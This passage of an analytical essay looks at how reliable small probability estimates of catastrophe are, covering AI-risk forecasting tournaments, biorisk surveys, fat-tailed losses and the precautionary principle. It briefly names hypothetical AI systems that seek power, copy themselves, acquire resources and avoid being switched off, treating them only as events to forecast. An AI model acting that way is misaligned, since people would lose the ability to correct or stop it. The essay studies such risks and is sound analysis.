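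The bias on time-varying questions is a plausible reason to think the estimates are too high, since a catastrophe could come on any day before the deadline. Impatience, one proposed explanation for the bias, can't apply here because reciprocal scoring paid nothing extra for an early catastrophe. The simpler explanation, that people expect change too soon, could still apply, but nobody has measured how large that error is for events this unlikely.

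Extremizing doesn't help either. With an exponent of 1.5, the simple formula turns 3 percent into 0.5 percent. If the client instead moves the forecast away from an assumed base rate of 1 percent, it becomes 5.1 percent. No known base rate can settle the choice, and after months of shared discussion the forecasters probably had little separate information left for extremizing to recover.

One check that does work is whether the estimates for separate causes add up to the estimate for any cause. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.13 percent for AI, 1.8 percent for engineered and natural pathogens together, and 0.05 percent for natural disasters. These add up to about 8 percent, close to the 9 percent they gave for catastrophe from any cause. For extinction, the same four causes add up to 0.47 percent, but they gave 1 percent for any cause.

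The estimates fit together well when they are a few percent and less well when they are a fraction of 1 percent, although medians don't have to add up, the pathogen questions came from a later survey, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind. Some people probably answered 1 percent for total extinction because it is the obvious way to say "very unlikely". Both points give some reason to trust the superforecasters' 2.13 percent for AI catastrophe more than their 0.38 percent for AI extinction.

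### A small number made from larger ones

An expert may reach an estimate of 3 percent by multiplying several larger probabilities, rather than by judging a very unlikely event directly, as assumed so far. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, a 30 percent chance that its developers then lose control of it, and a 20 percent chance that this ends in extinction. The product is 3 percent, but none of the three judgments is close to 0 or 100 percent.

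Lowering each factor by a third gives 0.9 percent, and raising each by a third gives 7.1 percent. Two experts could find each other's view of every step reasonable and still reach final estimates that differ by a factor of eight. Much of the spread between 0.25 and 12 percent among the AI experts could come from ordinary disagreements of this size.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an estimate in this form, and Hadshar lists its first four steps. Carlsmith gave 65 percent to the relevant kind of AI becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 80 percent to strong incentives to build and use it, 40 percent to versions that don't seek power being much harder to build than power-seeking versions that look attractive, and 65 percent to some of these systems then seeking power in ways that cause enormous damage, say over $1 trillion. The product is 13.5 percent. Carlsmith estimated a 5 percent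 chance of existential catastrophe, so the remaining steps must have a combined probability of about 37 percent.

Counting those remaining steps as one factor gives five factors in total. Doubling Carlsmith's odds for every factor raises the result from 5 percent to 17 percent, and halving them lowers it to 0.9 percent.

This changes which skills matter. A forecaster who multiplies three middling numbers doesn't need to be able to tell 1 percent from 5 percent directly. Good calibration between 20 and 60 percent would do, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were much better there than at the extremes. (Nobody has a record of forecasting what happens after developers lose control of an AI, though.)

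Breaking the event into factors also changes how much a common bias distorts the estimate. Suppose a forecaster hedges by moving every stated probability a tenth of the way towards 50 percent. If she judges the whole event directly and believes 3 percent, she will say 7.7 percent. If she instead multiplies three factors that she believes are 50, 30 and 20 percent, she will state them as 50, 32 and 23 percent, and the product will be 3.7 percent. A client who applies the same discount to forecasts made in these two ways will overcorrect one of them.

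Few of the tournament's forecasters seem to have used an explicit calculation. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that the teams' written reasons showed no quantitative models behind the estimates. But the arguments Hadshar summarizes follow a series of steps: whether advanced AI arrives in time, whether it would have the means and the incentive to kill people, whether it would be misaligned (have goals that conflict with human interests), and whether humans would put it in charge of important systems.

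For many superforecasters, though, the last step did require choosing among 1 percent, 5 percent, or an even smaller probability. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that leaving fewer than 5,000 alive would be extremely difficult.

Respondents to a survey after the tournament estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, which makes it possible to roughly separate the steps. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that transforms the economy to a comparable degree.

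| Median for extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The top row differs from the earlier figures because it covers only the people who answered both surveys. If AI could cause extinction only through AGI arriving by 2070, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a 22.5 percent chance of AGI by then, and the experts' numbers would imply 33 percent. This calculation is crude because the medians of two questions needn't come from the same people. Even so, it shows that disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a little of the gap, and that most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens afterwards. The experts' probability of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters' overall, and six times theirs when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

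### An average over opposed views

A figure of 3 percent can also come from someone who doesn't know whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

Now take a third person who thinks the concerned group has a 14.5 percent chance of being right and the sceptics have the rest. This person's estimate is

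0.145 × 20% + 0.855 × 0.12% = 3.0%

Almost all of the estimate comes from the first term. If the sceptics' figure were ten times smaller, the total would be 2.9 percent, and if it were ten times larger, 3.9 percent. But if the third person gave the concerned group twice as much credence, the estimate would rise to 5.9 percent. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether 1 in 7 is the right credence to give the concerned group's worldview, and depends little on the difficult question of whether the sceptics can tell 0.1 percent from 1 percent.

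The rule for combining the two groups' estimates matters just as much. The mean of the estimates is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. As explained earlier, the mean is the right rule for rival theories, but it requires weights, and equal weights are a strong assumption. The choice of rule also matters for the 2023 survey of researchers, where the mean is more than three times the median.

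More discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. The two groups started with estimates of about 25 and 0.1 percent. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on these topics and understood each other's arguments by the end, but converged very little. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 25-point gap.

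The sceptics and the concerned group were closer on two other questions than on their headline estimates. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group gave 40 percent. That set includes extinction, as well as an AI-caused fall in population of at least half together with a large drop in well-being.

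A steady risk of 0.12 percent per 78 years would add up to only 1.5 percent over 1,000 years. So the sceptics must think the danger will grow, or put most of their probability on the disasters short of extinction, or both. Someone who hears only "0.12 percent" could easily take it to mean that AI is safe, which the sceptics don't believe.

### The 2025 check on AI progress

Nobody can yet test the estimates for 2100, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of them, including questions on AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. It singles out four of these AI questions: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters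 get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An average as low as 9.7 percent doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were bad. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible scores on a benchmark into ten ranges and considers them equally likely. Whichever range the score lands in, the forecaster will have given it 10 percent, and may be perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration also requires the forecasts for outcomes that didn't happen. A check of yes-or-no milestones that covered only those AI had reached would be even worse, because whoever expected the fastest progress would always score best, as in the forecaster's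 dilemma.

The table is better suited to comparing the two groups. On each question, experts gave the actual outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the combined results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI improved, and if they amount to one observation, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

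The institute reports that models did much better than expected on the three benchmarks, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In climate technology the experts were further off, again because they expected faster change. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

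These were different experts, but both groups may have tended to expect rapid progress in their own fields. If so, that tendency would have produced the AI experts' better results on benchmarks, which makes those results weaker evidence that they understand AI.

The check is still a reason not to discount low AI estimates by a general rule. A client who had read that people overestimate unlikely events might have halved the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for the Olympiad, just before the event happened. One such event proves little, since about 1 in 43 events with a 2.3 percent chance happens. But the other three errors were in the same direction, so a discount based on elections or cheap contracts would probably have made these forecasts worse.

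Raising every AI forecast would not be safe either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the medians in a later set of forecasts were fairly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7. They expected 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, they were 20 points too low. Progress was still faster than expected where they missed, but a correction based on the 2022 errors would have overshot on FrontierMath.

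All of these questions are about what AI can do, which is only one factor in a forecast of catastrophe. If the superforecasters were badly wrong about timing and AGI is certain to arrive by 2070, their own conditional forecast implies that their median for extinction should rise from 0.225 to 1 percent. That is still below the experts' 2 percent, and further below the 6 percent the experts gave for the same condition. The rest of the gap depends on whether AGI would lead to extinction, which the benchmarks don't measure. This may partly explain why accuracy on the resolved questions didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

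### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction.

One way to justify a single-digit estimate is to count similar past events. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technology and government. That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a track record. A good record on elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction,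 and no record can show which of several very small probabilities is right for a unique event.

They add that a government has to be able to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it restricts. An official can't do that with an unexplained guess, and the range of guesses in the tournament makes it hard to justify picking one over another. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only average researchers' opinions, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

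The argument about justification seems right. A minister who closes an industry because the median estimate was 3 percent has not justified the decision. But the argument doesn't show that the estimates are too high, though Narayanan and Kapoor lean toward that view. They suggest that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high estimate has become a way to signal membership among people who work on AI safety. They leave out possible causes of underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. But where the burden of proof falls doesn't determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

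They also say that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust the forecasting specialists' over the AI experts', because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. The 2025 check, published after their essay, found no such difference overall, and the experts did better on the four AI questions in the table.

One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase these risks if nobody can estimate them. Another pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid before anyone tries to deflect it, while AI has no such baseline, because its developers work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. An estimate of 0.38 percent may therefore already reflect the precautions the forecaster expects people to take, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to take them.

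In the reply mentioned earlier, a product manager at Metaculus defends using numbers, arguing that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but a vaguer one, and that probabilities help people find where they disagree. In the manager's example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 percent. Both agree they would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives this attack a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened.

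These numbers contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a risk of one in a thousand, makes the total risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the one in a million the person started with. This mistake supports the reply's main point better than the example does, because no one could have found the contradiction if the person had said "negligible".

The same test applies to real forecasters. According to Karger, the sceptics in the institute's study gave about a 1 percent chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. This path therefore contributes 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, which is a tenth of their total, so their numbers are consistent.

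Forecasters' priorities didn't follow their probabilities closely either. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave the largest share to AI, perhaps because they thought work on AI risk was short of money.

### Is there a right number to find?

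*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that for some events there is no single probability that all reasonable people should reach. New measurements of an asteroid's orbit push everyone towards the same estimate, whatever they believed at first. But another year without an AI disaster is about as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and people's odds barely change.

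New evidence can push people further apart even when they all update sensibly. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. One observer sees this as proof that AI's abilities are outrunning human control, while another sees it as a warning that will prompt governments to act in time.

The institute's study fits this argument well, since the best short-term question would have closed only 1 of the 25 percentage points between the two groups. But the essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement unchanged is too strong. Suppose the concerned group expected a steady 20 percent risk every 78 years. They would then put the chance of surviving 1,000 years at only 6 percent, while the sceptics would put it at over 98 percent. Surviving that long would be evidence against the concerned view, unless its holders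 thought the danger always lay further ahead. It is enough to claim that the evidence will come too slowly to help anyone who has to decide this decade.

The essay also objects to definitions such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential", because no one could confirm that a loss was permanent. This is a good reason to prefer the tournament's definitions, which count deaths and survivors. It is also a reason to be careful with the 2023 survey, whose question included permanent disempowerment.

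If the evidence doesn't support a single number, perhaps forecasters should give more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that they separate three quantities that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe (C), how strongly it supports no catastrophe (N), and how much they don't know (I). Lohn calls C the "belief" in a catastrophe and C + I its "plausibility", or whatever the evidence doesn't rule out.

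Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because all the hidden sides might have stars too. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The corresponding formula is

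probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability. One forecaster who says 3 percent may have C = 0.03, N = 0.97 and no ignorance, while another may have C = 0.003, N = 0.097 and I = 0.9. The plausibility of catastrophe is 3 percent for the first forecaster and about 90 percent for the second.

Lohn also shows that the sceptics, at 0.1 percent, and the concerned group, at 25 percent, could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have much more evidence against one, and the concerned group would be almost entirely ignorant. Lohn doesn't think this happened. The concerned group pointed to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven out a less intelligent one, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so each group probably had evidence for its own side. But nobody had asked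 them the questions that would show how much each group thought it didn't know.

The formula implicitly assumes that the unknown part divides between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same proportion as the known part, which is only a tenth of the total for the second forecaster. Splitting the unknown part equally would raise that forecaster's probability from 3 to about 45 percent. Neither rule has much justification when this much is unknown.

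Combining experts' estimates makes the choice of assumptions even more important. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent are ignorance, the combined belief is 32 percent, because each expert adds some evidence for a catastrophe and none against. If they are evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. The second rule treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, so it gives a plausibility of 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important weakness of the method.

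Belief and plausibility are also no easier to check than probability. Lohn accepts that they may be less accurate, since analysts have more practice with probabilities, and defends them mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

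Those questions are worth asking, but ordinary probabilities can capture much of the same difference. An interviewer can ask each forecaster how much their 3 percent estimate would change after particular findings, such as AI models that resist being switched off, or ten years of widespread use without a serious accident. The estimate should barely change if the forecaster has solid evidence, but change a lot if they are mostly guessing, in which case an official can plan to ask again once the findings are in.

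## Acting on a small probability of uncertain size

A client who has to decide this year can't wait for forecasters to settle whether a risk is 1 or 5 percent, but often the same choice is right at both.

Suppose a measure costs C and prevents a share r of a loss L that has probability p. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth buying if

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The $20 million safeguard in the opening section prevented an entire $1 billion loss, so it broke even at 2 percent. Most measures prevent only part of a loss. For example, if three measures each prevent a tenth of a 10,000-unit loss, each saves 10 units on average if the probability of the loss is 1 percent and 50 units if it is 5 percent.

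| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Average gain at 1% | Average gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | +5 | +45 |
| 20 | 2% | −10 | +30 |
| 100 | 10% | −90 | −50 |

The measure that costs 5 is worth buying at either probability, and the one that costs 100 isn't worth buying at either, so a client considering only those two has no reason to care whether forecasters can tell 1 percent from 5 percent. The distinction matters for the measure that costs 20, and for any other that costs between 10 and 50.

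A client who works out the break-even probability first can ask forecasters just whether the risk is above or below 2 percent. (They should give their own number first, in case the 2 percent influences it.)

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the client thinks 1 and 5 percent are equally likely to be right. The average is 3 percent, so buying the measure that costs 20 units gains 30 − 20 = 10 units on average. If the client could learn the right figure first, they would buy the measure only at 5 percent, gaining 30 units half the time and nothing otherwise, or 15 on average. Learning the right figure first is therefore worth 15 − 10 = 5 units.

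Finding out is worth nothing for the measures that cost 5 and 100, because no answer would change the decision. It is worth the most, 10 units, for a measure that costs 30, because the client's average belief then equals the break-even probability.

Real advice is less reliable, and its value falls quickly as reliability drops. Suppose an adviser picks the right figure 80 percent of the time. The client's estimate rises to 4.2 percent if the adviser says 5 percent, and drops to 1.8 percent if the adviser says 1 percent. Because 1.8 percent is only just below the break-even probability of 2 percent, the advice is worth 1 unit instead of 5. Advice that is right less than 75 percent of the time is worth nothing here, because the client would buy the measure whatever the adviser said.

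Waiting for evidence would take even longer. If the risk recurs every year, the client would need 27 years without the event before their estimate fell below 2 percent.

### A yearly risk of 0.3 or 1.5 percent

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose fivefold, to 1.5 percent, on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by early 2026.

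The 1.5 percent estimate assumes that AI passes the test, while the 0.3 percent estimate should already include the chance that it would. The two are consistent only if the experts gave that at most a 20 percent chance, since a fifth of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent. They probably did, because most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. But the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

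The experts would not necessarily say 1.5 percent now. Someone who learns that AI passed a test years early may decide that epidemics are more likely, or that the test was a poor guide to what a terrorist could do.

In the same study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds of the risk. They would presumably remove a smaller share of the 0.3 percent risk, because more of that risk has nothing to do with AI. A client therefore can't apply the same r to both.

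The value of the safeguards also depends on the size of the loss. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models epidemics caused by lone attackers. It equates a rise in the yearly risk from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which also happens to be 0.85 points, to 12,000 expected deaths or roughly $100 billion a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and $8 million per death. The table uses that value per death to show the safeguards' yearly value, including the case where all the experts' probabilities are five times too high.

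| Deaths in an epidemic | Experts' probabilities are right | They are five times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1.4 million | $100 billion | $20 billion |

Safeguards costing $1 billion a year are worth buying in all four cases, and those costing $5 billion a year are worth buying in three. The number of deaths matters more than the error in the probability, because it changes the result by a factor of 14.

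In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. The respondents also predicted the result of a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median respondent expected 27 percent of the novices with access to AI to complete three core tasks, and 12 percent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

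After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. For a client acting on the median, the trial changed the decision only on measures with a break-even probability between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. If half the novices had succeeded, the median respondent would have said 1.3 percent, and the trial would have changed the decision on a much wider range of measures. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

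### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argues that forecasting research neglects the size of losses. A yes-or-no forecast gives the chance that a loss will pass some threshold, but not how far past it the loss will go, and the client suffers the whole loss. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. This can make sense if, for example, there is a 90 percent chance of a 1 percent rise and a 10 percent chance of a 20 percent fall. The market will probably rise, but its average change is −1.1 percent.

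How much the threshold hides depends on the kind of loss. If losses follow a normal distribution, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases is only 1.14 times the smallest loss in that group. Other losses have fat tails, which means that the chance of exceeding a large size x shrinks slowly, in proportion to x to the power of −α. If α is above 1, the average loss beyond a threshold K is

K × α / (α − 1)

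Taleb uses the example of α = 1.16, which matches the economist Vilfredo Pareto's finding that 20 percent of Italians owned 80 percent of the land. At that value, the average loss is 7.25 times the threshold.

One hypothetical disease has a 5 percent chance of killing 100,000 people but can't kill many more. Another has a 1 percent chance of killing at least 100,000, and its death toll has a fat tail with α = 1.16. The expected number of deaths is 5,000 for the first and 7,250 for the second. A client who chose to protect against the likelier disease would be guarding against the less dangerous one, even if the forecaster had got both probabilities exactly right.

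More uncertainty can move the probability and the expected loss in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with many small values and a few huge ones. If its spread parameter rises from 2 to 4 and its mean stays the same, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 16 to 2.3 percent, but the share of the mean that comes from values above it rises from 84 to 98 percent.

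Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, go further and call threshold probabilities "essentially useless for risk management purposes". This is too strong, because in the same example, raising the chance of the fat-tailed disease from 1 percent to 5 percent raises its expected deaths from 7,250 to 36,250. Expected loss doesn't depend on the probability alone, but a fivefold error in the probability produces a fivefold error in the expected loss. Taleb and colleagues themselves note that small errors in probability can produce large changes in payoffs, which is a good reason to want accurate probabilities.

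They estimate that α is below 1 for deaths in pandemics. The theoretical average is then infinite, and the break-even probability for any measure that prevents part of the loss is zero. But a pandemic can't kill more than the 8 billion people alive. With that limit, pandemics that pass 100,000 deaths kill an average of about 1.1 million people if α is 1 and 28 million if α is 0.5. The client can therefore use a finite loss, but its size depends heavily on α.

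Collecting more data on average losses won't help much. Taleb and colleagues calculate that the average of a fat-tailed quantity with a tail exponent α of about 1.13 needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They prefer to estimate α with extreme value theory, but there is no long record to apply it to for epidemics that people cause with the help of AI, or for nuclear tests.

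Forecasters could instead give probabilities for several thresholds, such as 1 million and 10 million deaths. But in the fat-tailed example, nearly half of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill over 10 million people. The probability of such an epidemic is about 1 in 21,000, which is too small to check against outcomes.

### Is the overestimation real?

Taleb also argues that people who seem to overestimate rare events may only be accounting for their severity. If α is 1.1, the average loss beyond the threshold is 11 times the threshold. Someone who says 11 percent for a 1 percent risk may then be giving a good estimate of expected loss instead of probability.

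Some people could seem to overestimate deaths because researchers compare their answers with a typical year instead of the long-run average. Suppose floods kill 100 people in each of 19 years out of 20 and 5,000 in the remaining year. The long-run average is 345 deaths a year. An answer of 300 is three times the number of deaths in a typical year, but it is close to the average.

Severity can't explain every overestimate of a small probability. A prediction-market contract that pays $1 pays the same amount however severe the event is, yet buyers of cheap contracts on Kalshi lost most of their money. Taleb accepts that probability is the right measure for fixed bets of this kind, so these losses need one of the other explanations given earlier. Severity also can't excuse a forecaster whose "5 percent" events happen 1 percent of the time, if the forecaster was asked only whether they would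 happen.

Mixing severity into the probability also misleads the client. Suppose a forecaster raises 1 percent to 5 percent because the fat-tailed disease would be so terrible. A client who then multiplies the 5 percent by the average death toll counts severity twice and gets 36,250 expected deaths instead of 7,250.

### Accuracy and caution together

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers reply that forecasting research and Taleb's warnings have different but complementary aims. They use signal detection theory, which treats how well someone distinguishes real threats from false ones separately from how readily they raise the alarm. Training improves forecasters' ability to distinguish threats, but it is up to whoever bears the losses to decide how readily to raise the alarm.

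By one estimate, superforecasters must flag about 16 percent of harmless cases to catch half of the real threats, while ordinary forecasters must flag about 31 percent. To catch 84 percent of the real threats, superforecasters must flag about 50 percent of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters about 67 percent.

Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible threats, of which ten are real. Responding to a threat costs 1 unit and prevents all the harm. The table shows the total cost of responses and missed threats for two sizes of loss.

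| Whose alarms the government follows | Real threats caught | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5 of 10 | 663 | 5,163 |
| Superforecasters | 8.4 of 10 | 663 | 2,103 |
| Ordinary forecasters | 5 of 10 | 812 | 5,312 |
| Ordinary forecasters | 8.4 of 10 | 832 | 2,272 |
| Nobody's: it responds to everything | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

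If a miss costs 100, the break-even probability is 1 percent, which is also the share of threats that are real, and better forecasters save the government about 150 units. If a miss costs 1,000, responding to every threat is cheaper than following any of these alarms. Even superforecasters with the best possible alarm level would then save only about 10 units.

The example supports Tetlock, Lu and Mellers for moderate losses and Taleb for enormous ones if the government can afford to respond to everything, but often it can't. With enough money for only about 160 responses, it would catch five real threats by following superforecasters and three by following ordinary forecasters, however large the losses are. The reply likewise says that governments can't prepare fully for every candidate threat and have to set priorities. It asks what a US president would have done differently in the autumn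 of 2019 after raising the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent.

The detection rates come from IARPA's questions, which left out events that looked unlikely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers admit that nobody has tested whether superforecasting methods work on extreme risks, and they expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. Their reply therefore shows that accurate forecasts of rare threats would be useful, but not that anyone can make them.

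### Acting on the larger number

A cautious client might act on the higher of two probabilities that forecasters can't tell apart, and so treat a forecast of 1 percent as 5 percent. The same rule underlies the earlier argument for treating 0.000001 percent as 0.001 percent. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris attribute that argument to some advocates of the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty about a serious harm doesn't justify failing to guard against it.

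If both figures are equally plausible, the rule of using the higher one only doubles the estimate, since the average of 0.000001 and 0.001 percent is about 0.0005 percent. With 1 and 5 percent, and the 10,000-unit loss from before, the rule changes the decision only for measures that cost between 30 and 50 units. A client who buys one for 40 units loses 10 on average. But if the higher figure of 0.001 percent has only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the rule overstates the risk by a factor of about 90.

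The rule also has no natural stopping point. Someone who can't tell 1 percent from 2, 2 from 4, or 4 from 8 would have to count 1 percent as 8 percent. And it may recommend against every option. If a new vaccine might have a rare fatal side effect, and going without it might allow a rare fatal epidemic, a regulator who takes the higher figure for both risks gets no guidance on which to choose. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle* describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's requirement that the version of the precautionary principle used to defend a measure must not also recommend against it, which would rule out this kind of result.

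Taleb and colleagues restrict the precautionary principle to harms that can spread and multiply through a whole system, as a contagious disease does. They want evidence that an activity with this kind of risk is safe before it goes ahead, and they compare the decision to leaving a plane when you doubt the pilot's skill. The restriction makes the principle more usable, but *False Dichotomy Alert* points out that someone still has to judge which stories of disaster are too improbable to act on. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, and people have told such stories about the Large Hadron Collider and genetically modified crops.

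Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, asks whether a precautionary rule can allow some trade-offs and still be consistent. Most defenders would accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe for a large enough ordinary benefit. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people support for benefits such as better medical diagnosis, despite warnings of catastrophe. To allow such trade-offs, a rule has to ignore either small differences in risk or risks below some threshold, and Stefánsson proves that both options cause problems.

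Suppose a planner follows a rule of ignoring differences in risk of less than 2 percentage points, and three policies carry risks of catastrophe of 1, 2.5 and 4 percent. Each step up in risk brings enough prosperity to be worth taking. Under the rule, the planner may prefer the 2.5 percent policy to the 1 percent policy, and the 4 percent policy to the 2.5 percent policy. But the 4 percent policy is 3 points riskier than the 1 percent policy, so the planner must prefer the 1 percent policy to it. These preferences are circular, so no policy is best.

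A threshold avoids the circle. But suppose the threshold is 2 percent, and two farm chemicals each carry an independent 1.5 percent risk. A regulator may approve either chemical but not both, because their combined risk is about 3 percent. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator can't assess chemicals one at a time as farmers apply for approval, and would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever propose. The break-even rule doesn't have this problem, because if each chemical's benefit is greater than its expected harm, and the two don't interact, the same is true of the pair.

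The proofs require only judgments about which outcomes are more likely, not numerical probabilities, so they don't apply when people can't make even those judgments. A supporter of precaution can also avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of Stefánsson's assumptions, and Steel reads the results as a list of the principles that such a supporter has to reject.

The proofs also do not directly refute the argument for acting on the higher figure, because that argument is about which probability to believe, and Stefánsson sets aside versions of the precautionary principle that concern belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* discusses one such version, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, under which false alarms are preferable to missed dangers when scientists are uncertain.

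A cautious client seems better off keeping the honest estimate and saying openly how bad the loss would be, because they will use the same estimate elsewhere. Someone who counts twenty separate 1 percent yearly risks as 5 percent each will budget for one disaster a year, when on average there will be one every five years. A client who believes the risk is 3 percent would turn down the measure that costs 40 units, which breaks even at 4 percent. If the loss could bankrupt them, they may reasonably count it as twice its monetary value, which lowers the break-even probability to 2 percent. They would then buy the measure without raising their estimate of the risk.
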